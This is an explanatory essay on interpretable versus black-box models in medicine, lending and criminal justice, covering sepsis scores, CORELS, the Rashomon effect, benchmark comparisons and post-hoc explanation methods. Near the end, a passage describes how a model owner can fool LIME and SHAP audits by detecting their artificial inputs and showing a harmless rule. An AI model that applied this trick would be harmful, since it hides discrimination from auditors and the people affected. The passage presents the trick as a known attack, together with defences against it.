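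Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that mortality at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey fell by 18% when its hospitals linked another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, directly to their emergency response teams. A high score now called the team automatically, so a doctor who distrusted the score could no longer block the alert. Hospitals can evidently get people to act on a score without explaining it.

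Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result more cautiously as an association and notes that the teams were also called out more often. The extra visits may have helped whichever patients received them, and how a hospital responds to a score can matter as much as a few points of AUC. The index is only moderately accurate, with an average AUC of 0.79 in a review of external tests covered in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

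### A model that saves lives on average

Even a trial that counts deaths can miss harm to a small group. Suppose a hospital network sees 10,000 cases of sepsis a year, and early detection cuts a patient's risk of death from 30% to 20%. Every ten early detections then save one life.

A readable model detects 70% of cases in every kind of patient. A black box with the same number of false alarms detects 80% in most patients. But it relies heavily on body temperature, so it detects only 10% in patients taking a fever-suppressing drug. These patients account for 200 of the 10,000 cases.

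| Patients | Cases | Caught by readable model | Caught by black box | Lives saved by readable model | Lives saved by black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the drug | 9,800 | 6,860 | 7,840 | 686 | 784 |
| On the drug | 200 | 140 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,860 | 700 | 786 |

The black box saves 86 more lives a year overall, but 12 fewer among people on the drug. If the test set came from a hospital that treats few patients on the drug, and only two of its 500 sepsis cases were taking it, the black box would catch about 80% of the 500, and testers would see no sign of a problem in that figure.

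Checking the group separately would not settle the matter either. The black box would probably miss both cases, but a model that catches 80% of everyone would also miss both 4% of the time. Across 50 groups of this size, a reviewer would expect about two such results by chance. With ten cases the failure would be obvious, because a model that catches 80% of cases has less than a one in a thousand chance of catching three or fewer. A milder failure, such as catching 60%, would take several dozen cases to establish.

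Even large test sets can include few cases of a disease in some groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues had data on nearly 200,000 visits, but only 36 sepsis cases among patients recorded as multiracial or of other race, and only 10 under the narrowest definition of sepsis. In a test of Epic's sepsis model for children, 166,943 emergency visits in New York included 189 cases of sepsis. The model caught 36% of them overall and 22% among Black children, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Dividing 189 cases by race, age and type of hospital leaves few in each group.

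London's argument still holds in one respect in the invented example, since banning the black box would lead to 86 more deaths a year. But the network could do better by using the readable model for people on the drug and the black box for everyone else, which would save 798 lives. To do that, it has to know that the group exists. It could search for cases in every group it can think of, but some understanding of the black box would narrow the search. If testers learned that it depends on temperature, they could ask a doctor which patients get infections without a fever.

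### Justifying a decision without explaining it

If the network knew about the 12 deaths and used the black box for everyone anyway, it would owe those patients a reason. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that such a reason matters more than an account of how the model works. They would replace the demand for explainability with one for justifiability, meaning an acceptable ethical case for how a model's use distributes benefits and harms.

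They start from a distinction in philosophy between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the service will test it. His wish to find out explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting recipients at risk.

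Courts already work with normative reasons. An appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and generally does not investigate what the trial judge was thinking. Babic and colleagues want people to treat models similarly. If an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the patient should hear why that is fair, for example because others need the organ more or are more likely to survive the operation. People have to work out this justification, since it requires moral judgement.

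The duty to justify a decision is stronger for some decisions than for others. Babic and colleagues see no sense in justifying every trade that an algorithm makes in a financial market. They think the duty is strongest for sensitive decisions about individuals and for decisions that allocate scarce resources such as organs. For decisions between these extremes, a person might have to apply for a justification. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it, though they still favour readable models where developers can build them.

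The proposal fills a gap, because no AUC can show whether 98 extra survivors in one group make up for 12 deaths in another. But the proposal is harder to separate from understanding than Babic and colleagues suggest. They imagine a transparent organ-allocation algorithm that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, and they argue that understanding this algorithm would reduce people's trust in it. Yet people could discover the unfair rule by reading the algorithm, while an audit of outcomes would probably miss it, since few auditors would think to compare patients by car.

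The same difficulty arises in another of their examples, in which a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. That may be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but not if the hospital's measure of sickness fails to detect illness in Black patients. Before anyone can justify the policy, someone has to find out how the measure works or test it against an independent one. Even a sound policy doesn't help Tom if a clerk typed his age wrongly. To correct the error, he needs to know what information about him the algorithm used.

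### A rule for approving an opaque model

Someone who has to approve a model that nobody can follow can ask five questions.

1. **Does the test measure the outcome that matters, for the decision the model will inform?** If it relies on billing codes, or on patients who received different care, ask for another test.
2. **Will the true outcome become known within months, for everyone the model scores?** If not, good test results cannot carry the approval. Use a model that experts can read, or leave the decision to people.
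3. **Has the model passed a silent test on the organisation's own recent cases?** Someone must also repeat the test regularly and have the authority to switch the model off. Until both are in place, wait.
4. **Does the test include at least ten cases of the outcome in every group that might plausibly fare worse?** Ask for several dozen if a moderate failure would matter. Where a group has too few, don't use the model for that group until experts have found out what it relies on there.
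5. **Can the organisation justify the result to the people it affects, and correct a mistake about any one of them?** If it owes them this and cannot do it, accuracy does not make up for the lack.

If the answer to all five questions is yes, there are good grounds for approving the model on its results. Epic's first sepsis model would have failed the first question, because its developer had tested it against billing codes. A hospital that has run the second version silently on its own patients is in a much better position, but it still needs evidence about deaths and its smaller patient groups.

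## Choosing between an interpretable model and a black box

Approving a black box on its results makes sense only if it has some advantage over an interpretable model, usually greater accuracy. If an interpretable model would perform just as well, an organisation that chooses the black box gives up the chance to inspect the model and gains nothing. An organisation considering a black box should therefore find out how well an interpretable model performs on the same task.

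### Rudin's claim and two proposals

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, debt and prior arrests. Rudin argues that if such data is well prepared, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin also reports finding no high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box while working in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

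One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition run by FICO. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, the kind that had exposed the asthma problem. Interpretable models predicted defaults as well as the black boxes, and the team won a prize.

The stricter of Rudin's two proposed rules for high-stakes decisions would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that case could count as false advertising. Developers can't charge much for a model that fits on an index card, so Rudin suggests paying them a lump sum and publishing the model. Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help.

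The weaker rule would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy, if any, is worth the opacity.

A ban on black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well is hard to enforce, because failing to find such a model may only mean that nobody searched very hard. Requiring sellers to report how an interpretable model performs alongside their black box is more practical, but it gives them a reason to build a poor one for comparison. Rudin describes researchers doing much the same when they tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Under either rule, someone other than the seller should build the interpretable model, and the buyer should decide before the test how small a difference in performance counts as a tie.

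### Searching for the best small model

A fair comparison needs a good interpretable model, and older methods often fail to find one. The usual way to grow a decision tree is to add whichever condition helps most at that moment and never reconsider it. Rudin notes that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

The alternative is to write down what a good model is and search for the best one. For rule lists and decision trees, Rudin's formula is to minimise

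(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

Size might be the number of rules, and λ (lambda) is the extra training error the developer will accept to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, an additional rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point, or 10 cases in every 1,000. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Rules | Training error | Penalty (λ = 0.01) | Total |
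|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0% | 0.01 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 36.0% | 0.02 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 33.5% | 0.03 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 33.0% | 0.04 | 0.370 |
| 10 | 30.0% | 0.10 | 0.400 |

The three-rule list has the lowest total, because the fourth rule removes only half a percentage point of error. With λ at 0.001, the ten-rule list would have the lowest total, 0.310. Choosing λ therefore means judging how much a shorter model is worth, and the developer should have to defend that judgement.

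Checking every possible list would take far too long. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called CORELS that rules out most lists without checking them individually. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't correct earlier mistakes. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.365, counting its error rate plus a penalty of 0.01 per rule, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of all cases. Any list that begins with those two rules must total at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so the algorithm discards them all.

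When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a lower total on the training data. A buyer can therefore rule out an inadequate search as the cause of a poor result, but another kind of model, such as a points score, might still perform better.

RiskSLIM, the algorithm that produced the five-item arrest score, minimises a similar sum but replaces the error count with logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. For a person with a predicted risk of 73.1%, the loss is 0.31 if police arrest that person again and 1.31 if they do not.

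### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS for racial bias. The result was this list, which predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years:

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
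| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other nine. CORELS was right for 66.5% of people on average and COMPAS for 66.0%. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points from one part to the next, so the difference is too small to show that either model is more accurate. Rudin adds that the two models made similar proportions of each kind of error.

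CORELS had an advantage because it learned from the same county's records that supplied the test cases, whereas experts had designed COMPAS around surveys. But Angelino and colleagues found that random forests, black boxes that can be trained on the same records, were no more accurate than the rule lists. COMPAS evidently got no measurable benefit in Broward County from using more than 130 factors and a secret formula. Both models were still wrong about one person in three, so although the result is a reason not to pay for COMPAS, it is a weaker reason to jail people based on three rules.

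Anyone can apply the list by hand and compare it with the RiskSLIM score. The table is based on the assumptions that none of these people has been arrested under a local ordinance and that prior offences and prior arrests are the same.

| Person | CORELS | RiskSLIM points | RiskSLIM risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 22, three priors | Arrest | 2 | 73.1% |
| Man of 25, three priors | No arrest | 1 | 50.0% |
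| Man of 19, no priors | Arrest | 1 | 50.0% |
| Woman of 19, no priors | No arrest | 1 | 50.0% |
| Man of 45, four priors | Arrest | 0 | 26.9% |

The models make the same prediction for the man of 22 but different predictions for the man of 45. RiskSLIM subtracts a point for being over 40, but CORELS doesn't use age once someone has more than three priors. Some difference is expected because RiskSLIM predicts arrest within three years and CORELS within two. But even models trained on the same data to predict the same outcome can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for individuals.

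### Why many models tie

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models, within some class, whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error in that class. If the best model misclassifies 32% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 33%.

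The set of about equally good models is often large because outcomes are noisy. Two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day, and police may rearrest only one of them. A model that sees only their records must give both the same prediction, so it will be wrong about one, however complicated it is. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise also makes complicated models do worse on new cases. Developers respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which are about equally good.

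When many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. Many complicated functions have a simpler one close by, as a wiggly curve has a smoother curve running near it. If all the functions near a good complicated model are also good, the simpler one is too. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that a simpler and nearly as accurate model exists under certain assumptions, including that the simple class of models can approximate the complicated one well enough. When that assumption fails, or when the data contain little noise, the argument gives no reason to expect a simple model to be nearly as accurate.

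Nobody can list the whole set for most kinds of model, but an easy test can indicate its size. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the same data. If they score about the same, the set is probably large and worth searching for a simple model.

Rudin recounts that more than 20 years ago Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), found that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs did equally well on the test sample. A colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights did slightly worse than Hoadley's scorecard. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

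Choosing between models with the same overall accuracy can still harm people. Someone has to decide whether the man of 45 gets the model that flags him or the one that doesn't. Rudin sees the freedom to choose as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. A defendant could fairly object that his liberty then depends on their preferences. If the models are readable, he can at least see what they chose and challenge it.

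### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Rudin had narrowed the claim to noisy outcomes, with "simple" covering additive models and carefully optimised trees as well as linear models. The usual additive model in recent comparisons is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an open-source version of the GA2M that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The main alternatives for tabular data are boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. These large neural networks take a whole set of labelled cases as input and predict new ones without training on that particular task.

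In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US health survey with 442,067 respondents to compare how well ten models identified people who said they had ever had a heart attack. They decided beforehand to count a difference of less than 0.005 in AUC as a tie.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
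| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |

The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When the models could also use a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a record of a chest scan, all ten scored about 0.89. Removing these two inputs lowered every score by about 0.05. Both can be consequences of a heart attack, so they are little use for screening people who have not had one diagnosed. Similar scores from different algorithms therefore suggest that a simple model may do as well as a complex one, but they do not show that either would score as well in actual screening.

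A small comparison by the EBM's own developers supports the same conclusion. For predicting high incomes, the EBM had an AUC of 0.928 and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, had 0.927. For detecting card fraud, both had an AUC of 0.981 (figures quoted in Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*).

A much broader test is less favourable. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, ran many methods on four collections of classification datasets. These are the average percentages of correct predictions:

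| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

On average, weighted by the number of datasets, the EBM scored about one point below CatBoost and 3.5 points below TabICLv2. When the task was to predict a number instead of a category, its average error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's. *TabTune* (2025) likewise reports that foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees.

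These results count against the strong version of Rudin's claim, that sophisticated neural networks cannot beat simpler methods on noisy tabular data. The evidence is limited, however, because Eisenberg and colleagues gave each model at most 1,600 training cases. A foundation model's earlier training should help most when data are scarce. In the heart survey, where 265,240 cases were available to TabICL, its lead over the EBM was 0.001. The collections also probably mix noisy problems with ones whose outcomes can be predicted almost perfectly, where Rudin would expect complex models to do better. A hospital with 1,000 patient records should still include a foundation model in its comparison.

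Logistic regression scores several points below every other model in the table, so beating it does not show that a black box is better than the best interpretable model. A seller who reports only that comparison has left out the best interpretable model.

Simple additive models miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several models on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. The number of rentals at 8 a.m., for instance, probably depends on whether it is a working day. An EBM with only single-input curves had a typical error of 100 rentals, and adding pairs of inputs reduced the error to 49.

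But adding terms for pairs of variables makes a model harder to read. Koike argues that the EBM's curves and heat maps are often too jagged for an expert to check against existing knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative uses 15 pairs and limits each to a single smooth hill or valley. It matched ordinary additive models on most datasets, but its error on the bicycle data was 66. Accuracy and readability can therefore conflict even among models that all count as interpretable. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) proposes plotting the best accuracy available at each level of simplicity, so that a buyer can see how much accuracy is lost with each step towards a simpler model.

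Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model and make only its last step readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a method that makes each prediction a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and reports results on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues tested versions of this method, which scored between 0.5 and 4.7 points below TabICLv2. Their own method, which fits a small linear formula for each new case, came within 1.6 points. Both methods use a neural network to calculate which past cases are similar, and nobody can follow that calculation. A loan applicant could learn which earlier borrowers counted against them, but not why the network rated those borrowers as similar to them.

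### When conditions change

A model that does best on a test may lose its lead when the patients or the economy change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models are safer in medicine and finance because complex ones learn patterns that soon stop holding. On loans from the company LendingClub, a neural network's AUC fell by 0.039 between its training data and later loans. The AUC of boosted trees fell by 0.020, while that of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020.

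Lukas also predicted deaths in intensive care, using 68,546 stays between 2008 and 2019. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 on later patients, while logistic regression stayed between 0.716 and 0.739. The network's lowest score, 0.740, was still slightly above logistic regression's highest. Lukas preferred logistic regression because its score changed less, but most of the network's apparent drop comes from starting with a training score, which overfitting inflates. A hospital that chose logistic regression for its stability would have ranked patients less accurately in every period.

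Other tests showed little difference. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models unchanged to the following year's survey, and the AUCs changed by no more than 0.002. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, sometimes using test cases deliberately unlike the training cases. EBMs stayed among the best at predicting numbers, and the rankings for classification overlapped too much to separate most methods. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will handle distribution shift, and a buyer should compare the candidates' scores on the most recent data available.

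### Images and free text

Rudin's claim is weakest for images and language, where Rudin acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate. Rudin attributes this partly to the low noise in these problems. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't vary by chance, so a more powerful model can keep improving and fewer models reach the same accuracy.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation in medicine, because whether a patient will die within a year is uncertain even when the only input is an X-ray. The other difficulty is that the pixels have to be turned into meaningful features, such as a shadow on the lung, and at present a neural network usually does this.

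One partial solution is to make the network compare parts of an image with stored examples. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by finding patches that resemble the head, throat or feathers of known species, then adding up the similarities. The network computes its prediction from these comparisons, and such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But the network doesn't show which aspect of the patches it matched. A radiologist might see a matching patch without knowing whether the match was due to the disease or to the scanner.

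When the data include free text, people can sometimes define the features by hand. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from sources that included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when engineers read the simple models, spotted mistakes in the data and suggested better features. A benchmark with fixed data cannot measure these improvements. The most accurate models the team found were small ones. Defining features by hand depends on experts knowing what to look for in the text, and it is unlikely to match a language model when the meaning depends on the wording of whole passages.

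### What an interpretable model costs to build

Computing time is a minor concern for most organisations. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree takes about 100 times as long to train as the usual method. Its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate. Interpretable models can be much faster at making predictions. The EBM scored 88,413 survey respondents in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

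Expert time is the larger expense. Someone who knows the field has to define useful features, say what would make the model readable and investigate odd results. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing items and rounding the points. RiskSLIM can solve moderately sized problems in minutes, but an expert still has to decide which items a clinic can measure reliably. Many organisations also have no analyst trained in these methods.

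Reading the finished model also takes time. If a doctor spent 15 minutes on each of the 56 graphs in the pneumonia model, reading them all would take 14 hours, and the doctor would have to repeat much of the work after every retraining. A five-item score takes minutes to read. Rudin argues that such effort is small next to the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This argument is persuasive for a tool that thousands of courts or hospitals will share, but a single clinic may lack the resources for the work.

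Reading the model also has to achieve something that a simpler method would not. In the heart survey, the EBM at first detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men and 75.4% in women. Deleting its terms for sex left a gap of about four points, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex cut the gap to about one point. Setting separate alert thresholds for men and women did equally well, and this method also works with a black box. The asthma problem was different because nobody would have known to correct it without first noticing the pattern.

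An organisation can limit the expense by stopping early. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and small trees, then trying additive models and more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. If boosted trees and a foundation model improve on the additive model's score by less than the agreed margin, there is no reason to use the black box. If they improve on it by more, the organisation should express the gain as the number of people affected. Two percentage points of accuracy mean 200 fewer errors in 10,000 decisions, and those responsible can weigh that number against the errors that someone could catch only by reading the model.

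## Checking that an explanation describes the model

Vendors of black-box models often supply a post-hoc explanation with each prediction, but the explanation helps only if it accurately describes the model. A doctor cannot judge its accuracy by whether it makes medical sense, because a network that has learned to read the metal markers on an X-ray could come with an explanation about the lungs. Checking accuracy requires comparing the explanation with what the model does, and the right comparison depends on the method that produced the explanation.

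### Four ways to explain one refusal

An invented example shows how the common methods work. A lender's black-box model predicts the risk of default from two facts about each applicant, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%.

| Missed payments | High debt | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

An applicant with both problems has a predicted risk of 60%, so the lender refuses the loan.

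A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Software finds it by searching for the nearest case with a different result. Without the high debt, this applicant's risk would be 20% and the lender would approve the loan. Without the missed payments, it would be 30%, which is still too high. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses three uses: understanding a decision, contesting it and changing future ones. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by entering the altered case. But the applicant does not learn how much the missed payments counted, and which case is "nearest" depends on how the software weighs a change in debt against a change in payment history.

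LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced this five-step method in *Why Should I Trust You?*

1. Break the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a document, patches of an image or the two facts about the applicant.
2. Create variants of the case with some parts removed, and run the black box on each one.
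3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs, choosing the one that minimises the sum of weight × (black box output − linear model output)².
5. Present the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

The lending example has only four variants. If the original has a weight of 1, each variant with one change has a weight of 1/2, and the variant with two changes has a weight of 1/4, the best linear fit is 1.1 + 23.3 for missed payments + 33.3 for high debt. For an applicant with both problems, the fit gives 57.8%, close to the black box's 60%. For an applicant with neither, it gives 1.1%, but the black box gives 10%. A linear formula cannot capture the way the two problems reinforce each other. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure such gaps and show them to the user. The coefficients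 also depend on the weights, and would be 20 and 30 if all four variants counted equally.

LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message gave the most weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

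SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction and averages over every possible order:

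φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is input i's share, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the inputs in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is 1/2. The calculation below starts from an applicant with neither problem.

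| Order | Missed payments add | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| High debt first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The shares add up to 50 percentage points, the difference between 60% and 10%. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

Missed payments have a Shapley value of 20 points, but without them the applicant's predicted risk would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the applicant's prediction and a baseline, so it can differ from the effect of changing that feature. It also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is someone with high debt and no missed payments, the missed payments account for all 30 points and the debt for none.

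Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the prediction. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this uniqueness means little, because developers can define v(S) in several ways that give very different results. One definition uses the average prediction among people who share the known inputs. Suppose a model uses only income, but postcode reveals income perfectly. Knowing either input is then enough to work out the prediction, so each gets half the credit, even though the model doesn't use postcode. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this that a lender uses postcode, or race.

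Saliency maps apply a similar idea to images. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. GradCAM uses the gradients at one of the network's last layers, which gives a coarser map. Guided BackProp discards negative values while calculating the gradients.

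A saliency map can show which part of an image a network uses without showing how the network uses it. Rudin prints two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

### When an explanation only imitates the model

Rudin argues that no explanation can match its black box perfectly. If one did, the owner could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. A reader who does not know which cases those are cannot trust the explanation, and Rudin concludes that the reader cannot trust the black box either.

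An explanation that matches the model's decisions 90% of the time can be even worse than that figure suggests. If a black box turns down 100 of 1,000 applicants, a rule that predicts approval for everyone matches it 90% of the time. That rule is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are the decisions that most need explaining.

An explanation can match all of a model's outputs but base them on different factors. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the reoffending data that Rudin has used, so a rule based on race can imitate a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this possibility when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may be linked to race only through age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions".

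The argument is strongest against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim can be exactly true, as the counterfactual about the applicant's debt is, even though no lender could use it in place of the model. The tests for such a claim are whether it is true and whether it tells the reader enough.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared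 its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp and its combination with GradCAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without learning from data. On a chest X-ray, such a map would probably trace the ribs and lungs whether or not the network could recognise pneumonia.

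In the Integrated Gradients map of one test image, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. A person looking at the map could easily have missed this change.

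Later work complicates the verdict on Guided BackProp. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew where a correct map should point. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both passed this version, so the result of a randomisation test depends partly on the images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. Some newer networks produce a map as part of their own calculation, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that one such network's maps also change when its weights do.

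A map that passes this test depends on the weights, but it can still highlight the wrong area. DeGrave and colleagues used a more demanding check on COVID-19 detectors, altering the highlighted parts of the X-rays and measuring how much the prediction changed.

### Hiding a biased model from its explainer

LIME and many versions of SHAP explain a black-box model by running it on artificial cases, made by mixing or removing inputs. Many of these cases do not resemble any real person, so a dishonest owner can add a detector to the model to identify them. The model then applies a discriminatory rule to cases that look real and a harmless rule to cases that look artificial, and the explanation describes the harmless rule.

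Researchers have shown that this attack works on several real datasets, including the COMPAS records. Their classifiers were extremely biased by race when deciding about real people, but LIME and SHAP explanations made them look harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. An auditor can also simply compare the model's outputs for real people with similar records. The owner cannot switch off a discriminatory rule for real people, because the rule has to act on them to do harm.

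### When methods disagree

Explanations of the same prediction can also conflict even when nobody intends to mislead. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

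Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. One of their models was a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS would rate the person high-risk. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

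The amount of disagreement depends on the data and on how it is measured. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels. A supplier can also choose a measure that makes methods appear to agree more. Any two lists of five inputs chosen from the same seven share at least three, so even methods that pick inputs at random would show at least 60% overlap.

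Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a Shapley value divides the difference from a reference case among the inputs. But disagreement lets a model's owner choose whichever explanation looks best, and practitioners have no agreed way to decide between them. In a further survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or admitted to having no rule.

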